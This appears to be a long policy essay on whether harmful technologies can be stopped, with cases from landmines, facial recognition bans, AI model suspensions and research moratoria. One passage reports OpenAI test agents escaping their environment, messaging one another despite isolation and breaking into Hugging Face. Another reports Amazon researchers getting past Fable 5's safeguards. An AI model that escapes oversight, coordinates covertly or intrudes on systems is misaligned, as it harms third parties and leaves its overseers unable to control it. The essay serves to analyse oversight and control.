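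More than 160 countries joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and together they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines. Legal trade in these mines almost disappeared. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, but for years the stigma against mines seemed to restrain some countries outside the treaty. Members also cleared large areas of land, which people could farm again.

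Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a huge scale. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland announced the same intention in April. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026 respectively.

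All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments argued that they couldn't give up a weapon that Russia was free to use. Mines are cheap and can slow an invasion while a small army calls up its reserves. Opponents replied that mines mostly hurt civilians, and that a rule for wartime is worth little if countries drop it when war seems likely. They also doubted that mines would add much to modern artillery and drones. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so the threat from Russia wasn't enough by itself to make a country leave.

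Leaving was harder for Ukraine, a member since 2006, because the treaty doesn't let a country at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and some other members disputed that Ukraine could do this.

The Ottawa treaty meets the first two conditions of control fairly well in peacetime. Members report their stocks, outsiders can watch their destruction, and the means are simple. Its authority is much weaker, because it depends on the consent of governments that can leave with six months' notice. As for timing, destroying a mine in a warehouse prevents the harm completely, but clearing one from a field often begins after someone has lost a leg. Destroying old stocks still has some value after a withdrawal, since a country that wants mines again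 must buy or make them. But making them isn't difficult, and officials in Finland and Lithuania said in 2025 that they planned to make them.

### Facial recognition: bans in US cities

Police use facial recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with a database of named faces. Critics object that it could let the police track anyone in public and that it makes mistakes, which many tests have found to be more common with dark-skinned people. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed after the software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo.

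In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition software. The ban also covered information that others had obtained with the software. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and other cities then passed their own bans. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 by also restricting private businesses. None of these cities could stop companies from selling the software elsewhere, or stop state and federal agencies from using it.

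Officers could get around the bans on facial recognition by asking a colleague in another town to run a search. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least thirteen searches from a neighbouring force since their city's ban in 2020. Police in San Francisco had asked outside agencies for at least five searches, though none produced a match.

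Police can also receive the results of a restricted technology from a private group, as happened in New Orleans. The city banned facial recognition in December 2020, then in 2022 allowed searches in investigations of violent crime. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that a private camera network had been scanning faces in the street and sending alerts to officers' phones since 2023. The police chief had paused the alerts in April. Officers hadn't run the searches themselves, but the alerts gave them a form of live surveillance well beyond what the 2022 rule allowed.

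San Francisco's and Boston's facial recognition bans were still in force in 2025, but other agencies could do more and more that the bans didn't cover. That year, reporters revealed that federal immigration agents were using a phone app to identify people by their faces. City councils have no power over those agents, even within city limits.

These bans only partly meet the conditions of control. Passers-by cannot see a face search happen, and an officer's report may not mention it. Reporters mostly uncovered the breaches through police records and interviews. The city can discipline its own officers, but it has no authority over the neighbouring force that runs the search. A wrongful arrest may also happen long before anybody learns how the police chose their suspect.

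The bans probably reduced the number of searches. Thirteen known searches in about four years is very few for a city of nearly a million people, and some forces without a ban run hundreds a year. The true number may be higher, since some searches may not have come to light. Still, an officer who has to ask another force to run a search will probably do so less often than one who has the software.

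### Why the CFC ban held better

The availability of substitutes explains much of the difference between these cases. A family with a new fridge doesn't care which gas is inside it, so the CFC ban affected ordinary users very little once manufacturers had changed their designs. The police have other ways to identify a suspect, but these are often slower, and a detective with a blurry picture and no witness may have none. The governments that left the mine treaty and their critics disagree about whether mines have adequate substitutes.

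Detecting violations also matters, but it can't preserve a rule that governments no longer want. Better monitoring would not have kept five countries in the Ottawa treaty, because they announced their withdrawal publicly and followed the treaty's own procedure for leaving. Exposure did work in the CFC case, because the Chinese government had little to gain from protecting some foam makers and risked damaging its reputation if it did.

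Military value is probably the hardest obstacle to stopping a harmful use. A government may fear that obeying a ban on mines will cost it territory, and this fear grows when a rival outside the treaty uses them. CFCs didn't raise this problem, because no country becomes safer by having more of them than its neighbour. Governments may have the same fear about controls on nuclear supplies, but those controls can at least rely on the scarcity of the materials, whereas almost any country with an explosives industry can make a mine.

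A final difference is that the CFC ban closed the factories, so anyone breaking it had to set up illegal production, while the city bans left working software that officials could still reach by phoning someone who had it. Rules against particular uses of AI will usually leave the technology available too, because the same model has both lawful and unlawful uses. To enforce such a rule, a city or country needs records of who used the system and for what, and a way to stop its officials from getting the same result through somebody else.

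## Can an AI system already in use be shut off or withdrawn?

A company can shut off a hosted model within hours because it controls the servers. It can also remove a single feature or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous.

Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, but governments can still put pressure on the people and companies that distribute, run or use it. A hosting site can take down the files, a cloud company can refuse to run the model for its customers, and a court can punish a user who commits a crime with it. These measures make the model harder to find and riskier to misuse, though existing copies keep working.

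Courts have taken a similar approach to other kinds of information. As Perez (2026) describes in *The Law of Stop*, the European Union's highest court held in 2014 that search engines must sometimes remove links from the results for a person's name, even if the linked page is lawful. The page stays online, but far fewer people find it. An order to a large hosting site could similarly make a dangerous model harder to find. However, Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and other instruments and found none that applies to the sites that distribute models.

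### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. It released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later Anthropic withdrew both versions from all users.

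The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amazon passed its concerns to the Trump administration. On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down itself. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source who said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes.

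Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction, to say that a letter imposing export controls was coming. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

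The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after an absence of about 18 days. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

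It is still unclear whether the danger justified the order. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could get around the safeguards, and a US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. But the administration never published a specific finding. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration.

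If Anthropic and those experts are right, suspending Fable 5 didn't stop the use that worried the government, because an attacker could have used another model. One of the models Anthropic tested, Kimi K2.7, comes from a Chinese developer of open-weight models, so a letter to Anthropic had no effect on it.

The legal basis was also unusual, because export-control law is meant to keep goods and knowledge from foreigners, and officials used it to recall a product. Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed any compulsory licensing. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written three days after the order, called the government's authority plausible and the facts unclear. A critic writing in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asked who gets to order such a shutdown, and on what evidence. Anthropic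 accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

The episode showed that a company can quickly withdraw an AI system already in use. Anthropic took less than five hours to withdraw a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. But the withdrawal was much broader than the order, because the company knew too little about its customers to separate those the order covered from the rest. The episode may also have made later orders less effective. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a rival model as free from the risk of export controls, and that the US defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models. A similar order would not cut off customers who follow Palantir's advice.

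### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into Musk's social network, X. At the end of December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The account below is based on press reports from January and February 2026, and its dates and figures need checking before use.

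The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. On 9 January X allowed only paying subscribers to request images from Grok on the network, which made users easier to identify but left the feature working. Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In early February Reuters reporters found that Grok would still make some such images.

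xAI could have switched off image editing on the first day. It had the same technical control over Grok that Anthropic had over Fable 5, and the harm was in plain view. But the company was slow to use that control, and regulators who open an investigation usually need months to reach an order. The national blocks came faster because those governments acted on internet access and didn't need xAI's cooperation. They affected only users in those countries, and a determined user could get around them.

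Changing the model also didn't remove the images that people had already made and shared. Removing those is up to the platforms that carry them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law enacted in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had a year to prepare, so this duty didn't yet apply in January 2026.

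### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Fable 5 went offline in an evening although nobody had shown that it had caused any harm, while Grok stayed online after publicly harming many people. Perez examined how such cases usually end and whether the obstacle to withdrawing a system is technical or legal. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, which in May 2026 contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003.

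Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop his classification rules. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Perez settled some of their disagreements himself and the rest by rules he had set beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 241 |
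| Somebody could have stopped it but didn't | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority to carry it out or require it | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology for it was missing | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, about 80 per cent of the total. Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program US courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Researchers and lawyers documented its errors for years, but no institution was responsible for withdrawing it. His example of missing technology is a Tesla that drove under a white lorry in 2016, killing the driver, because its cameras couldn't tell the lorry from a bright sky.

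Only 32 of the 241 stops came from automatic cut-offs built into the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off the system in the remaining 34.

The finding that nothing stopped most systems is fairly robust within this catalogue. In 80 per cent of incidents, the two AI models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Nothing stopped it in 83 per cent of the 677 incidents that they classified identically in every respect. However, agreement between the models doesn't prove that a classification is correct. When Perez re-examined 24 harder cases on which they agreed, he changed his classification in five.

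A stop is also hard to define precisely. A shopping mall took its security robots out of service a few days after one of them knocked into a child, and Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. Yet he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Both companies acted after the harm, so he seems to have applied his rule unevenly.

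The choice of incidents matters more, because the database includes only failures that became public. If a bank notices that its lending model is faulty and switches it off before it refuses anyone a loan, journalists will probably never hear of it. Perez acknowledges this. His 80 per cent figure therefore describes reported harms, and the share of all faulty AI systems that somebody stops in time could be much higher.

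The claim that the gap is usually legal is much less secure. The AI models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent of cases, and they scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More importantly, Perez told the models in advance to treat AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He reasoned that victims mainly lacked a right to have the content removed and a remedy that worked across borders. But he also noted in his rules that platforms can't reliably screen out such content beforehand, which is a technical gap.

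Both AI models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing legal authority. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share of the missing stops would fall from 80 per cent to about 41 per cent. This is a deliberately harsh test, since some of those cases might have counted as legal gaps anyway. Still, the 80 per cent figure depends heavily on how deepfakes are classified.

Among the cases Perez counted where there was no stop, the authority to stop the system was missing in about nine in ten where the harm was economic or social, but in only one in five where it was physical. For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, the technology to stop them was missing in 30 of 35 cases. The numbers are small, and most of these agentic systems were vehicles and robots. Even so, a new law alone probably won't make agentic systems stoppable,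 because somebody first has to build the means of stopping them.

Perez also reports no incident, among the 1,213, in which a stop was infeasible in principle. This means very little, because his definitions count a stop as "possible but absent" even if nobody had yet invented the technology for it, as with the Tesla. His rules also resolved leftover disagreements in favour of feasibility. And a stop could mean any way of interrupting a particular harm, such as blocking a fake video, whether or not anyone could recall the model that made it, so the finding gives no reason to think that a government could withdraw an open-weight model.

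### What the law lets authorities do

The EU has the widest legal powers to stop AI systems already in use, under its AI Act of 2024. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, including manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, building face databases by scraping pictures from the internet and, with some exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work. These bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

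In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the amendments add bans covering AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. That is almost a year after the Grok images. An authority dealing with a similar case from then on can treat the system itself as unlawful, instead of relying only on rules about what platforms publish.

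National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that breaks the EU AI Act and presents a risk, within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't act, the authority can itself restrict or ban the system. For general-purpose models, which many different products rely on, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is formally a request, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission could not enforce these rules before August 2026.

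Withdrawing a hosted model under Article 93 of the AI Act would be simple. The provider of an open-weight model could take down its own copy and warn the companies it knows are using the model, but could do little more. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back from the companies that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it, and a provider can do none of these to a copy that someone else has downloaded to their own computer.

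In a survey dated 4 October 2026, Perez describes the powers of the Commission and national authorities but mentions no case in which they had used those powers to halt an AI system. This is only weak evidence that there had been none, because he wasn't counting uses. European authorities have stopped AI services under other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

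The AI Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. No public authority has the power to press that button, so the decision falls to the company using the system, which must suspend it if the company has reason to think that normal use presents a risk. That company may know little about how the system works, and it loses money by stopping. The July amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

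Only seven of Perez's forty instruments contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service. Vietnam's 2025 law lets state agencies require that a system be suspended or recalled after a serious incident. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Perez doubts that this power would work in an emergency, because no single agency is responsible for preparing for a shutdown.

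The United States has no AI law that lets the government halt a running system, so officials turned to export controls in June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, would require large developers to be able to cut off users and shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after an incident. Congress had not passed it by early October.

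US regulators have sometimes made a company destroy a model. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had trained face-recognition software on customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete both the software and the facial data it had extracted from the pictures, since deleting only the data would have let the company keep what it had gained. The regulator had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. An order like this relies on a known company that fears punishment for lying, so it can't work against thousands of unknown people with copies.

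### Knowing what to switch off

A company with the power and the means to stop an AI system may not know that it should. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the technical report it published in August.

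OpenAI was running these agents on its own account, so it had the means and authority to shut them down at any point in those nine days, but it didn't know what they were doing. Hugging Face could see the attack, which is the first condition of control, but could only defend its own systems. Neither company could stop the attack at its source until someone connected it to OpenAI's agents.

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody was watching closely enough to notice at the time. The target's good defences limited the damage, but a victim with weaker security might have learned of the intrusion much later.

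Laws that require companies to report incidents would help only partly. EU deadlines run from two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of incident, and California normally allows fifteen. These periods suit investigations better than emergencies. California and New York do require reports within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, although New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. But a company can't report an incident that it hasn't recognised as its own. Perez adds that neither state's law specifies what officials should do with the reports they receive.

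### Nadella's emergency brake

After several such incidents, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed what he called an emergency brake for AI models. In a post on X on 10 October 2026, quoted in The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that companies should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start. He wants an authorised person to be able to halt any model at any time, even partway through its work. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026) adds that he wants companies to treat powerful models as potential insider threats and not to rely on their makers' assurances.

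Nadella's other proposals are as important as the brake. He wants to keep the model separate from the software that directs its work, and to put the safeguards outside the model, where it can't easily interfere with them. He also wants every significant action to leave a record that people can read and the model can't alter. If OpenAI had kept and checked such records in July, it might have found its agents sooner.

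The proposal doesn't define the authorised person. It could be a government official or an employee of the business that uses the model, the company that built it or the cloud provider that runs it. These people would often disagree. In June 2026 the US government thought Fable 5 should be withdrawn and Anthropic didn't, and a brake wouldn't have settled which of them was right. Nadella also doesn't specify what evidence would justify pulling the brake, or who decides when the model can start again.

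People may not use a shutdown control even when one is available. In February 2026 a man's shirt got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and people walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. An employee who can halt a company's AI system has more reasons to hesitate than those passers-by, because a false alarm could cost the company a great deal of money and get the employee fired.

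Stopping a model in the middle of a task can also be difficult or harmful. An agent may use a model from one company, software on a second company's servers and tools belonging to a third. Instructions the model has already issued may still go through if only the model is stopped, and an agent that loses one tool may find another. Stopping the system doesn't reverse payments or restore deleted files, and a hospital that depends on it may suddenly have to work without it.

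Perez proposes that an emergency order should name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire after a short time unless the authority renews it, and state the conditions for restarting. Systems would have to check that a stop command is genuine, because otherwise an attacker could use a fake one to shut down a bank. He would also require a delay before some irreversible actions take effect, for example by holding a transfer before it settles. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI.

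Microsoft's 2022 standard for responsible AI has some of the same gaps as Nadella's post. Perez notes that under the standard, developers must make sure that overseers understand when and how to interrupt a system, but don't have to build a way to interrupt it. Microsoft could close that gap for the models on its own cloud by changing its standard and its contracts. It couldn't do the same for an open-weight model running on somebody else's machine, because whoever runs the copy decides whether it has a way to be interrupted.

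## Can research be turned away from a dangerous direction?

Research comes before release, so anyone who redirects it can act before there is anything to recall. But, as Collingridge would have predicted, nobody has seen the harm yet, so scientists have to give up an experiment because of an argument alone. They are still easier to steer than most people who use a technology. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg points out that criminals are already breaking the law, whereas scientists mostly work openly, in organisations that try to obey it, and want money and prestige from the rest of society. Drug use is still widespread after decades of prohibition, but scientific research on the same drugs has fallen drastically because of it.

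Funders have the most direct influence over research. They can refuse to pay for a kind of experiment, or attach grant conditions that bind a whole university, but they can't stop anyone who finds money elsewhere. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Sandberg notes that privately funded work on embryonic stem cells continued, and that some states paid for more of it to keep the research from moving overseas.

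A review committee at the scientist's own institution can examine a plan before work begins, and demand changes or refuse permission. Its members understand the work, but they are also the applicant's colleagues, and their employer wants the grant. A journal editor can reject a paper or cut the methods, but only after the experiment is done. In 2011, after a Dutch team and an American team had each made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. The board changed its mind a few months later, and both papers appeared in 2012.

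Professional norms cross borders more easily than laws, and they influence anyone who depends on colleagues for jobs, invitations and co-authors. Criminal law can be used against people who don't care what their colleagues think, though usually after the event and within one country. A government or charity can also reward safer work with grants, prizes or promises to buy the result. Rewards don't require anyone to detect a violation, so they may affect even scientists whose plans nobody knows about.

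### Recombinant DNA: a pause that ended on purpose

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating what they called recombinant DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how some of them feared that the experiments would carry genes for cancer or drug resistance into new organisms, which would then escape from the laboratory. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already put off one of his own experiments after colleagues objected. In April 1974 he gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in July the group published an open letter in *Science*.

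According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the group asked for a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an international meeting, and a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draft guidelines. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the voluntary halt "universally observed". No inspectors visited laboratories, so this can only mean that nobody found a breach. The claim is still believable, because few laboratories could do the work and the people who asked for the pause stood to gain most by ignoring it. They also asked for a pause of only a few months, with a meeting at the end.

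That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists as well as lawyers and journalists. They agreed that the research should resume under strict rules, with stronger precautions for riskier experiments. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces NIH's 1976 guidelines to this meeting. NIH could withdraw funding from universities that broke the guidelines but had no such power over private companies, most of which promised to follow them anyway.

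The pause delayed research by about seven months. The precautions were a greater burden, but NIH relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. Commercial interest hardly declined, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause.

The Asilomar conference of 1975 changed how scientists did recombinant DNA research. Hardly anyone had wanted to end that research, so the conference is a weak precedent for asking scientists to abandon a subject. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

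### Gain-of-function research: a pause, a panel and a ban

The ferret experiments of 2011 were gain-of-function research. Supporters of such work hope it will show which natural viruses could start a pandemic, but opponents fear that the research itself will cause one. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily. Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten of them.

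The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review risky proposals instead. The panel reviewed only a handful, partly because the agencies that funded the research decided which proposals to send. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a much broader restriction, with new rules to follow within months. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus work.

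The White House approved a policy on high-risk life sciences research on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies. The policy forbids federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function work and restricts some research abroad. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the definition of such work covers seven outcomes, including an agent that spreads more easily, resists treatment or evades immunity. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of this work.

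Earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new rules are based on the possible consequences of a project. A scientist can check a list in a minute, but a list misses any pathogen nobody thought to include. A test based on consequences covers new pathogens too, but it requires scientists to predict results before they have done the experiment. A cautious university may then turn down harmless projects to avoid losing its funding.

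*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) cites infectious-disease experts who said the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, had said when Trump signed the order that this research doesn't protect anyone from pandemics and might cause one. The disagreement is largely about whether surveillance of wild viruses or work on harmless strains can answer the same questions. If so, little is lost under the ban. Otherwise, the country will miss out on a vaccine or a warning, and nobody will be able to trace that loss to the policy.

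A funding ban normally doesn't restrict private laboratories, but the US ban on federal funding for gain-of-function research may affect them. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that privately funded investigators could also face new oversight and reporting duties. The policy doesn't bind laboratories abroad that need no American money, and it places few restrictions on computational work. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor the overlap between biology and AI, but the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

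### Heritable genome editing: a near-universal objection

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. The girls are publicly known as Lulu and Nana (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Scientists condemned He almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

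Almost every means of control was available in this case, but none worked in time. Chinese guidelines already forbade what He Jiankui did. Chinese investigators said he had forged the ethics approval, so institutional review never took place. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans and disapproved, but none of them stopped him. His prison sentence may deter others, but it could not undo the edits to the twins' genes.

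In March 2019 a group of scientists that included Paul Berg called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. In May 2025 three societies for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium, and they repeated the call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) after reports of new commercial efforts. The reasons, according to Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026), are a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. The point about need is strong for most inherited diseases, because clinics can already test embryos and help parents choose an unaffected one. The few couples who could only have affected embryos don't have that option.

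Scientific societies have no authority over start-ups. In 2025 the American companies Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive took an interest in editing embryos. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but privately funded laboratory work is mostly legal. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, cites a Bloomberg report that Bootstrap Bio might hold its trials in Honduras, where it could avoid American rules.

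Two of the three companies have since closed because of lack of money and internal conflict. Manhattan Genomics lasted about four months, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, and its co-founder Cathy Tie plans another company to do some of the same work. Preventive launched with $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The calls for a moratorium may have deterred other investors, but nobody has shown that they did, and the closures are poor evidence that scientific disapproval deters people with private money. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reports that neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had disclosed which diseases it meant to target, so outsiders couldn't judge the medical case.

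### Mirror life: the makers change their minds

Many of the molecules in living things have a mirror-image form, as a left glove mirrors a right one, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed forms. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) adds that it could behave like an invasive species and spread deadly infections through much of the natural world.

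Some of the people who gave this warning had planned to make mirror life themselves. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, was working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the group doesn't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. The letter had little effect for 32 years. The 2024 warning came with a long technical report, and from scientists who were giving up a goal of their own, so nobody could accuse them of trying to hold back a rival.

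Researchers also gave up little by stopping. No mirror organism exists. The Congressional Research Service reports that some scientists think the first is more than ten years away and would require a great deal of money. No one earns a living from mirror bacteria yet. Much of the hoped-for benefit, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, comes from mirror-image molecules that chemists can make without a living mirror cell.

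Deciding what to do about those molecules is now the hard part, because the same tools could serve a drug company and, much later, somebody who wanted to assemble an organism. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes two articles in *Nature* that September, one of them on whether research on the molecules should stop as well, and meetings in Manchester and at the National Academies on where to draw red lines. A line close to the finished organism would block little useful research, but it would also let everyone get closer to making one, so a single laboratory that later crossed the line would have less left to do.

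ECOticias reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy will not fund work aimed at making mirror organisms, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. None of these bodies can ban the research. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties now because both take a long time. They also advise against relying much on countermeasures, so prevention has to be the main protection against mirror life.

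### The Soviet programme: research that nobody could see

In each of these cases outsiders eventually learned what the scientists were doing. The Soviet Union showed how a ban can fail when research is kept secret. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and then it greatly expanded its secret programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines, did much of the new work and came to employ tens of thousands of people. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was planning to use the new genetics in weapons.

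The convention had no inspectors. A member could take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found the story plausible. Proof of the wider programme came only from people inside it, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. American scientists then visited Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

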